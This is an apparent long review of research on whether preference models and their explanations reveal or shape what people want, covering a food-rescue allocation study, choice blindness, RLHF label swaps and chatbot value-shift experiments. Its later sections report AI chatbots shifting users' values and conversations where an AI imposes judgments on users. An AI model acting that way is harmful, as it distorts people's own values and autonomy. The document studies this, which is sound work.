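Lee and colleagues gave people both kinds of comparison. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteer drivers deliver donated food to organisations that feed people. Staff chose the recipient of each donation and were unsure how to balance efficiency against equity. The researchers set out to build an algorithm to recommend recipients, based on models of what staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations thought was right.

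Twenty-three people took part, and 15 completed every stage. In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions, each of which described two recipients and asked which should get the donation. The descriptions used factors such as travel time, the number of people the organisation served, the poverty rate in its neighbourhood and the number of weeks since its last donation. Participants thought aloud as they chose. The researchers then fitted a weight to each factor, using a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model that has the normal distribution in place of the logistic function. They also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the weighted sum predicted people's answers best.

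In the second session, participants wrote a scoring rule by hand, deciding how many points an organisation should get for a high poverty rate or a short drive, and tried it out on three to five pairs. Anyone whose views had changed by then could answer more questions so that the researchers could refit the learned model to their current thinking. Thirteen people did, answering another 50 to 100 questions each.

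Before the third session, participants answered 50 new pairs. A researcher then showed them two graphs on the same scale, labeled "Model X" and "Model Y", without saying which was the learned model and which was their own hand-written rule. They went through every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answer. Ten people then picked the learned model as the better representation of their thinking, and five picked their own rule.

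In the first session V1, a volunteer, sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. While writing the scoring rule, V1 decided that size should not matter at all, and then used the next round of pairs to check whether that principle held up in new situations, a method similar to Rawls's. V1 made this discovery before seeing the learned model. It came from having to put a number next to "organisation size", and a paper form with no model behind it would have prompted the same decision. The opinion V1 changed after seeing both models was about algorithms. V1 had doubted that one could be of any use in such complex decisions, but finished the third session trusting it "wholeheartedly".

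R2, who came from a recipient organisation, saw a learned model that matched 90% of his answers to the 50 new pairs and a rule that matched 76%. He chose the rule, even though it contradicted 12 of the answers he had just given. He believed that policy should rest on principles and not on case-by-case decisions. He accepted that the learned model described his answers, but he didn't trust those answers or stand by them.

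Reflective equilibrium allows a person to keep a principle that conflicts with 12 of their judgments, if the principle is good enough. R2's case is harder to reconcile with the idea that a model of someone's judgments shows them what they want, because the better the learned model described his answers, the more faithfully it reproduced judgments he rejected. He may still have learned from the comparison how far his habits were from his principles, but he could not learn from the model which of the two to keep.

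The experience of F3, an administrator at the charity, also supports the idea. The pairs had reminded her of day-to-day operations, and she had focused on things like travel time. Her hand-written rule gave more weight to income and poverty. When she compared the two models, she liked the rule as a way of pushing herself beyond operational thinking. But she decided that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice, and chose the learned model. Her rule described an ideal, and the model of her choices seems to have helped her see that she wasn't prepared to run the charity by it.

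A sceptic could reply that judging the pairs had put F3 in a dispatcher's frame of mind, that writing the rule had put her in an idealist's, and that she simply preferred the first. Lee and colleagues suspected something similar. Many participants found the pairs emotional because they thought of real organisations, whereas V1 described writing the rule as "robotic".

### What the ten-to-five result can bear

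The two-to-one preference for the learned models suggests that people recognised themselves in them. Across the 14 participants with complete figures, the learned models also matched an average of 83% of the 50 new answers, against 78% for the rules. But many participants had refitted their learned model after writing the rule, so the model was newer and closer to their current thinking. The new questions also used pairs, like the questions the learned models were fitted to. A test that asked people to approve or reject general policies might have favoured the rules.

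Participants may also have been able to tell which models were theirs despite the anonymous labels, because the learned models gave each factor a score that rose or fell in a straight line, while the hand-written rules often went up in steps. R2 said he chose his rule because of how he had made it, which suggests that he knew which graph was his, unless he thought of that reason after the researcher told him.

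Some of the five who chose their rules were correcting the model rather than disowning their judgments as R2 was. Four of them said that their rule was better at including the factors that mattered and excluding those that didn't. A learned model might, for instance, give an organisation more weight the larger it was, even though the participant never wanted that. A straight line can't express a preference for mid-sized organisations, however many pairs a person answers. Choosing between two whole models hides partial agreement, since someone might accept every line on a graph except one. The newer method of Wojtowicz and colleagues, in which people respond to each inference separately, would record such agreement.

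For one participant, the learned model matched 56% of the new answers, little better than a coin toss, while the hand-written rule matched 80%. Lee and colleagues noticed that accuracy tended to be low when people said they were applying their rules inconsistently. People who choose inconsistently may gain the most from a clear description of their priorities, but a model fitted to their choices is least able to provide one.

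The clearest case of someone reconsidering after seeing a model involved other people's models. Staff at the charity had assumed that volunteers would care most about short drives. When one staff member saw that the volunteers' models gave travel time less weight than she had expected, she began to question the weight she gave it herself. "Maybe [volunteers] don't care as much", she said, adding that the people an organisation hears from are the ones who care. She had learned something about the volunteers that was relevant to a priority she held partly for their sake. This resembles the baseball experiments, where people improved once they learned something about the outside world.

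Other participants were reassured to find that everyone gave priority to poorer neighbourhoods. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most. Neither reaction involved the participants seeing their own priorities differently.

The study can show that such changes happen, because V1, R2 and F3 each described one in some detail, but not how common they are or what caused them. There were 15 people at the end and no comparison group, and the researchers who interviewed them had also built the models. Lee and colleagues warn against reading much into their counts. Participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs, but the baseball students were just as content with feedback that didn't help them. Nobody in the charity study saw a sham graph made from another person's answers, so we can't tell how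 many would have accepted one as their own.

Even so, the procedure gave people what reflective equilibrium requires: judgments, a principle in their own words, a second principle fitted to the judgments, and a list of the cases where these conflicted. Most preference models give their users only a ranking. Participants said that working through the pairs and then writing rules helped them consolidate their beliefs into principles they could apply consistently. The procedure took about two hours to reveal and settle V1's indecision about size, a kind of indecision that people can have for years without noticing.

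### When the judgments belong to an institution

412 Food Rescue's record of past donations was another source of information about its priorities. In that record, 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. According to Lee and colleagues, this was not a deliberate strategy, and it happened partly because staff tended to remember the organisations they had recently given food to. A model fitted to the record would have described the charity's behaviour accurately but misrepresented its intentions.

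The researchers instead let the participants' individual models vote on each donation, giving the staff's models the most weight, and tested this on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index was 42, compared with 68 for the staff's actual decisions, on a scale where 0 means that every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 means that one receives them all. The median distance was also slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. By this measure, the charity came closer to its goal of spreading food more widely by asking people what they thought was right than it would have by studying its past decisions.

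An institution's habits can still be worth examining. Zhang, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberating with AI*, fitted a linear regression to 2,207 past applications to a master's programme at an American public university. The model used 18 features, including grades, work experience and scores on the GRE, a standardised test for graduate applicants. Nine students and seven faculty members then met online in small groups, with students and faculty in separate sessions. They examined the weights, selected the features they thought a model should use, discussed their selections and looked at the results. The researchers wanted to help participants discuss how to make better decisions, not to automate admissions.

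The weights surprised the students. Work experience counted strongly in an applicant's favour, and research awards counted slightly against them. "I'm actually really surprised at how much the GRE is taken into account", said one student, who wondered whether the test scores were meant to offset the advantage of attending a prestigious university. Faculty members were less surprised, perhaps because most of them had served on an admissions committee. One faculty member could see from the weights how much past committees had relied on a test that the programme no longer used.

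The surprised student had learned something about the university, but her own priorities were not in the data. Faculty members who had served on the committee could look for their own habits in the weights, though the regression had pooled their decisions with everyone else's. If half the reviewers cared only about test scores and the other half only about experience, the pooled weights would show a moderate concern for both, which would not describe anyone on the committee.

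This was true even of the participants' "individual" models. Each person selected the features, but the weights still came from the committee's past decisions. Two students said they would have liked to set the weights themselves. A participant who left out the GRE would see how to predict the old decisions without it, not whom the participant would have admitted. In the charity study, by contrast, every weight came from the participant's own answers.

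Participants did change their minds about particular features. The student who was surprised by the GRE had valued awards in the abstract, but after looking through individual applicants' profiles, she decided that awards were "completely irrelevant". She revised her stated objective, but the profiles prompted this, not the weights, so she might have reached the same conclusion by reading a stack of applications. Another student had left out whether applicants were the first in their family to attend university. After seeing that the group's model used this feature and didn't penalise those applicants, she said she would have included it. She had learned how the model would treat the feature, and she may have wanted to protect those applicants all along.

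Zhang and colleagues considered measuring whether people made better decisions after using the tool, which required knowing which admissions had turned out well. The university didn't collect job details for its graduates and had no later information about applicants it had rejected. The study therefore has no before-and-after comparison, and the evidence that the tool improved anyone's judgment is what participants said during the sessions and in interviews.

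The discussions may not show everything people thought. Faculty members tended to avoid discussing gender and ethnicity in detail as a group, though some said more about diversity in private interviews. One was hurt by a colleague's argument for keeping the GRE and looked away from the screen. She also mentioned differences in seniority among the session's participants. If they had each worked alone, examining models of their own judgments as the charity's participants did, they might have revealed different priorities.

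Some of the university's reasons were also missing from the data. The researchers could not use essays or letters of recommendation because of privacy. One student, puzzled by two applicants whom the committee had admitted and the models had rejected, concluded that something like the essays must have made the difference. The flat-hunter could point out that the rental website had missed the light, but nobody in the sessions could say for certain why an earlier committee had made a particular decision.

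An institution also can't disown its choices as easily as one person can. R2 could throw out his answers by saying he didn't trust them. One faculty member, looking at applicants the university had accepted but his models had rejected, said that "we overvalued" the quantitative part of the GRE, but he was one of many people who had a say. Another worried about "reinforcing the committees of the past". Students and faculty also disagreed about which mistakes were worse. Nearly all the students preferred a model that would admit some people whom past committees had rejected, because it gave them a chance. Faculty worried more about admitting students who would then struggle. The regression could not settle that disagreement, because it was fitted only to decisions that faculty had made.

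## The view that explanations shape what people say they want

F3, the food charity's administrator, weighed travel time and poverty differently in the two exercises. She may have had the same priorities throughout, and one exercise measured them badly. Or she may have had no settled priorities until the exercises made her form some. In that case, the model fitted to her choices can't have uncovered priorities she already had.

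If people often work out what they want while someone is asking them, a model's explanation can easily influence what they conclude. They read it while they are still unsure, and it is presented as a description of them. They might adopt it and then sincerely report that it was right about them.

### Preferences that depend on the question

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic produced the classic evidence in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. People often chose the safer bet, but they usually asked more for the riskier one when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each. In the first experiment, 73% of the 173 students asked more for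 the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

Psychologists call this a preference reversal, and no single set of utilities can account for it. If someone would sell the safer bet for $4 and the riskier one for $5, the riskier bet should have the higher utility, and the Bradley–Terry model would predict that they usually choose it. The standard explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the dollars on offer, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but replicated it instead.

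Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Kanwal and Tran build on this tradition. A defender of stable preferences can answer that people know which bet they like better but are bad at pricing it. Their choices would then still be evidence of what they prefer, but this answer poses a problem for the rental website, where the flat-hunter has to judge a price, "$150 a month".

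Baruch Fischhoff, who worked with Lichtenstein and Slovic, argued that the problem is worst on unfamiliar questions. People who have faced a choice many times may have an answer ready. On a new question, they have only general values to start from, and the questioner's wording can influence what they conclude. The flat-hunter knows they dislike high rents and long train journeys, but may never have worked out how much more rent they would pay for a shorter journey.

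Any explanation of the flat-hunter's weights also has to use some unit, and the unit may affect their response. The website could say that the shorter commute is worth $1,800 a year to them, or that they are paying about $25 for each hour saved, assuming two trips a day on 220 days a year. Both statements are faithful, because they restate the same weight. Yet someone who found $1,800 extravagant might find $25 an hour reasonable and leave the slider alone.

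### Defending a choice they didn't make

Preference reversals happen while people are answering, but an explanation usually comes afterward. Supporting this view therefore also requires evidence that people will accept a wrong account of a choice they have already made.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in some trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. As Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, people noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials. In the others they explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had originally picked wasn't wearing any. Psychologists call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

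Moral opinions are harder to swap without people noticing. When Hall and colleagues secretly reversed people's answers to a survey on moral issues, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals at the time, but some still went on to defend the opposite of what they had marked.

False feedback can also change what people want afterwards. In a later experiment with faces, people who had received the wrong photograph became more likely to choose the face they had first rejected when they saw the same pairs again.

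The experiment that most resembles a preference model took place during a Swedish election campaign. Hall, Johansson and colleagues gave voters a survey on issues that divided the two main coalitions, secretly altered their answers to favour the side they opposed, and asked them to explain those answers. They then added up the altered answers and showed each voter a total that favoured the opposing coalition. Voters noticed no more than 22% of the alterations, and 92% accepted the total. When the researchers asked again how they would vote, 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions. In polls at the time, at most 10% of voters were open to a switch.

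The voters had not only seen a false summary of their preferences but also argued for it aloud, and the arguing may explain much of the effect. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues tested this in 2018 and found that altered political answers still affected people's opinions a week later. The effect was considerably larger among people who had given arguments for the altered answers. An interface that shows people an inference and asks them why it is true might therefore strengthen their belief in it, even if it is wrong.

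### Swapped answers in AI training tasks

Wu tried the same trick on a task that AI companies use to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one. After ten of these choices, they saw one answer labeled "You selected this response as the better one" and had to justify it. In four of those ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

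One person had chosen an answer that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after "the moon and the sun". The person praised this second answer as specific and accurate.

That case was atypical. Wu used language models to sort the 200 written justifications by which answer they drew on, then checked the results by hand. Only 42 drew on the swapped answer. Another 69 matched the answer the person had actually chosen, as if the person had not noticed the swap and was still defending their own choice, and 71 were too vague to trace to either answer. Nine people had noticed the swap but never objected, as they revealed in a questionnaire afterwards. The false feedback clearly influenced the justifications in about a fifth of the trials, far fewer than the 91% in which people did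 not object.

People probably had weak preferences to begin with. Their choices agreed with the labels already in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The swap came after they had chosen, so it could not have corrupted those choices, and Wu did not ask them to choose again. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether existing training data are wrong or whether the swaps changed anyone's preferences.

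Wu's participants failed to object to a plainly false statement about a choice they had made seconds earlier. This matters for explanations because a website might treat a missing objection as endorsement, meaning a person's agreement that a description of their preferences fits them. The participants would have been even less likely to spot a wrong weight inferred from dozens of choices over several weeks.

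A model's accuracy may not reveal the problem either. In a separate experiment, Wu randomly flipped some labels in a public set of human comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered a small model's accuracy on unaltered comparisons by only 4.5 percentage points, but flipping about 16% was enough to halve the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers. Real influence on people's choices may not be random, and it can even raise a model's accuracy if it makes people choose more as the model predicts.

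### Teaching people to choose as the model assumes

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to influence the preferences people express. Algorithms for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training that uses reward models, assume some rule by which people turn what they want into choices. Researchers usually try to find a rule that describes people better, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to follow the rule the algorithm assumes.

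The researchers taught people a computer game about a delivery van. In a simple version, each move loses one point, a coin earns one and reaching the destination earns 50. People then compared pairs of short clips of the van's route. Suppose the van starts six moves from its destination. In clip A, it spends three moves collecting two coins and ends up seven moves away. In clip B, it drives three moves straight towards the destination. Clip A has the higher score so far, −1 compared with −3, but the van in clip B can finish with 44 points and the van in clip A with only 42.

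A person who judges the clips by partial return, the score so far, will prefer clip A, while someone who judges them by regret, the points a route loses compared with the best possible play, will prefer clip B. Either measure can replace utility in the Bradley–Terry formula, but an algorithm that assumes the wrong one will interpret the person's choices incorrectly.

The researchers tried several ways of steering people towards each rule. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the intended rule, first in a control group and then in the group they tried to steer.

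| What the researchers did | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number for each clip | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught people to use the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Taught the rule, then switched to a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying a number is the closest of these to an explanation. Participants weren't told to use the number, but when they saw it, about three-quarters of their choices matched whichever rule it reflected. Even changing "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people's choices towards partial return. Rewording the question did not clearly move choices towards the regret rule, and neither did training people on one game before switching them to another, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate.

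The display experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the other experiments had only nine or ten per group, each of whom compared 50 pairs. The researchers also excluded many people who misunderstood the game or didn't pay attention, including 33 of the 60 in the wording experiment. The large effects are convincing for people who understand a task well, but the size of the smaller effects is uncertain.

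People could follow a rule without fully agreeing with it. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who had learned partial return rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, against 6.3 for regret, but their choices matched the two rules about equally often.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count this influence as a benefit because they don't think it changes what people want. The researchers had taught everyone in the game the same objective, to score points, and only the way people expressed it in their choices changed. In most of the experiments, algorithms that learned from the influenced choices also produced near-perfect play more often. The clearest exception was training in partial return, where the researchers attributed the poor results at least partly to a lack of certain kinds of clips.

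That defence works in a game, where the researchers know the objective independently. Suppose the rental website trained its users to think in dollars per ten minutes, and its predictions improved. Users might be expressing the same priorities more clearly, or they might have picked up new ones along with the method. Held-out accuracy would rise in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

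### Talking it through with a chatbot

Influence doesn't require a rule or a false statement. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) reports a study in which 200 American adults advised strangers on real dilemmas. In one, a person was deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city, although their partner liked the city they lived in. Participants advised on three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each.

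Only the second round involved AI. Fifty people each talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and another 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. The chatbots' instructions named no values. Each chatbot was instructed to act as a "thinking partner" and not to advocate values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma.

The questionnaire measured how much importance people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and care for others. People rated each item from 1 to 6, and those who had talked with a chatbot moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal values than those who had read the text. That is 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, similar to the effects of experiments designed to change people's values. Most of the shift came from values to do with personal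 success, and people's concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms.

The shift had largely gone within minutes. After the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the chatbot groups differed from the readers by −0.06 to 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and the whole session typically took under half an hour. The effect of the altered political answers in Strandberg's experiment lasted much longer, possibly because people believed those answers were their own and had argued for them.

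Even a brief shift matters if a system records it. If the flat-hunter talked through their move with a chatbot and then set the commute slider, the website would save that weight and use it for months. Rahman and colleagues warn that values collected straight after a conversation may partly reflect the conversation. They suggest measuring people's values beforehand, by a separate method, or again after a delay.

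The experiment can't show which part of the conversation mattered. People in the chatbot groups spent about 3.7 minutes longer on the second round, and the extra thinking might have had the same effect without a chatbot. They were also considering other people's problems, and nobody showed them a description of their own preferences. How highly they rated the chatbot did not predict how far their values moved.

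### Governing how preferences form

If no way of asking is neutral, every question a designer chooses will influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran propose governing that influence, an approach they call Constructive Alignment. They treat a person's preferences as changing over time, partly in response to what an AI system does and how its interface presents the options. They also treat preferences as layered, ranging from passing wants to practical goals, a sense of identity, and lasting values.

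A system built this way would still try to improve the person's life, but within five constraints. It should avoid setting their passing wants against their deeper commitments. The person should approve of where they have ended up when they look back. The system should not move their preferences too far or too fast, or add to the factual errors those preferences rest on. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

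Kanwal and Tran express each of the first four constraints as a formula. To limit how far preferences move, they compare people's average preferences under the system with what they would have been under some baseline. In simplified form:

sum over time of (gap between the two averages) ≤ B, and no single gap may exceed δ

Suppose the preference is how much users value a ten-minute shorter commute, and the baseline is the same website without its "$150" display. Without the display, users give an average value of $150 in each of four weeks. With it, the weekly averages are $140, $120, $100 and $100. The gaps are $10, $30, $50 and $50, for a total of $140. If the total limit B is $200 and the weekly limit δ is $40, the total gap is within its limit, but the weekly gap exceeds its limit from the third week.

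The formula measures the size of an influence but not its direction, so a display that leads someone to drop an expensive habit uses up as much of the limit as one that leads them to take it up. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is a poor standard when existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and that a human tutor may be a better comparison in education. They leave the choice of baseline and limits to others, and they have not tested the approach on people.

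Asking people afterwards whether they approve also has a weakness, because the system may have helped form the preferences they use to judge it. Most of the Swedish voters endorsed a political profile that the researchers had invented. A persuasive enough system could pass this test by making people content with whatever it had done to them, which is a good reason to limit the size of its influence as well.

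Some precautions don't require the whole framework. The rental website could ask the flat-hunter for their own estimate before showing its $150 figure, and ask again a week later. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they commit to a choice. These steps would let a designer see how much the answers changed after the display, though they wouldn't make the answers free of influence.

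### Clarifying someone's values or replacing them

A conversation can help someone work out what they think or give them a conclusion, and a limit on the amount of influence does not distinguish the two. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) needed that distinction for *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. After filtering out irrelevant conversations, they used a language model to rate the rest, from none to severe, for their potential to distort the user's value judgments.

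A conversation rates as "none" if the AI helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment. The rating rises as the user leaves more of the judgment to the AI, particularly when the stakes are high or the AI sounds very confident. In one example of moderate potential, a student wants to study art but their parents favour engineering, and the AI tells the student that the parents are right and to listen to them. In severe cases, the user treats the AI's values as more authoritative than their own, for instance by telling it that they trust its judgment more.

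Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate or their judgments or actions don't fit their own values. A change in behaviour alone doesn't count as disempowerment. An AI that only agrees with a judgment the user has already expressed isn't distorting that judgment. Users who disagree or ask whether the AI is sure are probably clarifying their values, which is appropriate under the criteria.

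Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for value distortion. The researchers measured potential because a person's own values are rarely clear from a transcript. They also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as expressions of regret, and found none for value judgments. This is weak reassurance, since people who didn't notice their values shifting would not regret it. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average.

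These criteria depend on who appears to be doing the judging, so they would miss some of the influence that the experiments found. The chatbots in the study by Rahman and colleagues left every decision to the user, and most of those conversations would probably be rated "none", even though people's reported values changed. The criteria could also miss a false description of someone's preferences. If a system said "you care most about your commute" and the user agreed, the exchange would look like an AI confirming a value the user already held. The criteria are better at identifying people who knowingly defer to an AI than people who believe they made up their own minds.

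### Influence can also improve an answer

People who think that explanations can reveal preferences can accept all of this and reply that influence doesn't make every revision worse. The flat-hunter who lowers the commute weight after working out the yearly cost has been influenced by arithmetic. V1, the food charity's volunteer, made up their mind about size because writing a scoring rule required it. Kanwal and Tran themselves write that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable".

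The experiments on choice blindness relied on deception, whereas a faithful explanation tells people something true about their choices. A true statement can still mislead by its emphasis, as "$1,800 a year" might, but the person can check it against what they remember and ask for the figure in another form. People who analyse their reasons sometimes make choices they later like less, but that doesn't mean they would do better knowing nothing about how they choose.

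A system that gave no explanation would still shape people's preferences. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to their feeds altered the emotions they expressed in their own posts, without any attempt to persuade them. A rental website that hides its weights still puts flats near the office at the top of the list. After a month, the flat-hunter may think those rents are normal and a 40-minute commute is unusually long. If the website showed its weights, they could at least object to them.

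The evidence also suggests that some preferences are easier to influence than others. People noticed reversed moral opinions more often than swapped faces, and Kanwal and Tran cite research in which making a choice changed people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. An explanation is therefore less likely to change a firm conviction than to shape a weak or uncertain one.

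This reply holds for people with firm preferences, but they have the least to learn from a model. People who want help finding out what they want are usually unsure, which makes them the most likely to accept whatever the model shows them. Only a comparison with sham explanations could show how often that happens. If the flat-hunter had never put a price on ten minutes until the website showed one, then the price they settle on isn't a discovery, even if it suits them well. It may still be a good price if it rests on correct facts and they would stand by it a month later, when looking at other flats with no number on the screen.

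## Do explanations change objectives, or does seeing more cases?

The flat-hunter has already looked at dozens of flats by the time the website shows them its $150 figure. If they later decide that ten minutes are worth only $100, the figure, the flats or both may have changed their mind. Perhaps they noticed that the cheaper places further out had gardens, or that 40 minutes on a direct train bothered them less than 25 minutes with two changes. Comparing the $150 with the $100 can't show how much of the change came from the figure and how much from the flats.

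If people revise their priorities just as often without the figure, the website's designers could help them equally well by showing more flats, without the risk that people adopt the figure just because they saw it.

People who label examples to train a classifier often change their idea of the category as they label. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) called this concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. Someone labelling web pages about travel may begin with flights and hotels in mind, and then come across a shop that sells suitcases. If they decide that suitcases count, they may have to relabel an earlier page about hiking boots.

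### Labels that change without an explanation

In *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016), nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, each expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed about 37 labels. The changes were statistically significant for six of the nine.

The test, called a test of symmetry, compares how many labels changed in each direction. A careless labeller whose standard hasn't changed should switch pages from "yes" to "no" about as often as from "no" to "yes". Suppose an expert who used only those two labels changed 25 pages from "yes" to "no" and 12 the other way. The test statistic is (25 − 12)² / (25 + 12), or 4.6. Carelessness alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so this expert's standard has probably become stricter. A split of 19 to 18 would give a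 value close to zero. The test would miss an expert who became stricter about shops and more lenient about blogs by the same amount, so some of the other three may have changed their standards too.

The experts only labelled pages and saw no explanation of their own decisions, so explanations can't have changed their categories. Seeing more pages may not have been the only cause, though. Over four weeks, people forget how they settled doubtful cases, and they read and talk about other things.

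People can change a label without changing their objective. *Exploratory Training*, a preliminary study of people labelling real datasets, points out that labellers may have to learn about the data before they can label it correctly. Its example is marking abnormal values, which requires learning what normal ones look like. Someone who marks a reading of 400 as abnormal and then discovers that most readings are around 390 will change the label. They know more about the data, but their objective is still to catch abnormal values.

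### Keeping the doubtful cases together

In ordinary labeling, a person answers a question such as "Is this a cat?" by putting each item in one of two piles. A lion has to go in one pile or the other, where nothing sets it apart from the rest. Structured labeling, the remedy that Kulesza and colleagues proposed in 2014, lets people make groups inside each pile. In Amershi's example, one group holds the items that are definitely cats, and others hold lions, cat posters and blogs.

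People tag the groups, which helps them remember what they decided earlier. Someone who decides after an hour that posters don't count can move the whole group of posters to the other pile instead of finding each one. People can also merge or split groups. An assisted version recommends groups and shows similar items to help people decide.

Kulesza and colleagues studied concept evolution and these two tools in five experiments, one of them a controlled lab study. Amershi reports that people revised their labels more often and labeled more consistently with structured labeling than with ordinary labeling. Both differences were statistically significant, and people preferred the structured tools. People can revise more and still be more consistent if they use the groups to bring their old labels into line with their new idea of the category.

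Moving a group gives a system more information than moving the flat-hunter's slider does. If someone moves "cat posters" to the other pile, the move identifies exactly which distinction they have drawn. They also can't be correcting a model's mistake, because the labels were their own. They may still see the old labels as slips and say they never meant to include posters.

These results also make it harder to tell whether an explanation caused the revisions that followed it. Structured labeling kept people's past decisions in view and made them easy to change, and people changed more of them. A display of feature weights with sliders also makes revising easier, so people might revise more often even if they ignored the weights.

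### Errors, rival models and counterexamples

CueFlik is a program that learns to recognise a kind of image from examples. In *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) tested whether looking at several possible models during training helps people, compared with only answering questions about single images. According to *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), the researchers added a visual history of earlier models, undo and redo, and ways to remove labels or return to an earlier model. People used these features when they had them, and produced better models in the same amount of time. One participant said that working without revision "felt a little like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key".

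The improvement occurred on difficult concepts, where first attempts are most likely to go wrong. But judging one model better than another requires a fixed idea of what the models should recognise. The experiment therefore shows that people revise their labels as they work towards what they want a model to recognise, but it doesn't show whether what they want changed.

Sometimes a distinction is missing from both the model and the person's instructions. If a mail sorter has no feature for video games, it may treat a message about a hockey video game like one about real hockey. Alice may never have thought about the difference. Chen, Suh and colleagues (2018) call the model's side of this problem feature blindness. People can't realistically list every unusual item in advance, so their tool, *AnchorViz*, lets them explore unlabelled items by meaning and look for ones that the classifier gets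 wrong.

*AnchorViz* (Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2019), a longer account, reports that this exploration turned up more errors than two standard ways of picking items to check: a form of random sampling, and uncertainty sampling, which picks the items the classifier is least sure about. Uncertainty sampling misses errors the classifier makes confidently, such as filing video games under hockey. Early in training, people using AnchorViz also needed fewer labels to build classifiers about as good as those they built with uncertainty sampling and keyword search.

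Counting errors again assumes that the category is already settled. For Alice, the video-game message would be an error only if she already had a view about whether it belonged in the category. If she had no view, she would have to decide when she found the message, and her decision would add to her objective.

Machine learning practitioners also leave gaps in their objectives. *Model Sketching* (2023) describes a tool for making a rough version of a model out of concepts that people understand, such as profanity, racism and sarcasm for a program that moderates online comments. Seventeen practitioners tried it, and *Model Sketching* reports that it shifted their attention from technical details to what the model should consider, and helped them find gaps in how they had formulated the problem. Filling such a gap changes the stated objective. But the sketch is both a model and its explanation,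 so the study can't separate the effect of reading the concepts from the effect of seeing what the model does with them.

A small pilot study with robots shows two ways people can misstate an objective before they see more cases. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), five people specified which features mattered to a robot's task. Two included unnecessary features. When the task was to put a flower on a pan and only shapes mattered, they added colours because they weren't sure how each feature would affect the robot. The other three left out features that mattered. When the task was to put an object on the blue pan, they specified the destination's colour but forgot its shape, because they had trouble imagining other scenes the robot might face.

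People were better able to see what could vary when they were shown counterfactual scenes, in which one thing had changed, and were asked what the robot should do. Someone who has only pictured a blue pan may not think about shape until they see a blue bowl beside it. The researchers had fixed the correct features in advance, so participants were completing a description of someone else's target. But people describing their own target would be prone to the same oversight.

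*Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built on the idea that people learn a concept by seeing one aspect vary while others stay the same. Its example is a person who defines a sandwich as two slices of bread with meat in between. A grilled cheese sandwich fits the definition except for the meat. If the person agrees that it is a sandwich, they have to change "meat" to "any filling".

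The tool, Mocha, first learns readable rules from a few texts that the user has labelled. A language model then writes new texts that still match a rule but to which it would give a different label. Mocha shows the unchanged words in grey and the changed ones in black, and highlights where the rule would go wrong. The user accepts or rejects the suggested labels, often for several texts at once, and Mocha relearns the rules from the answers.

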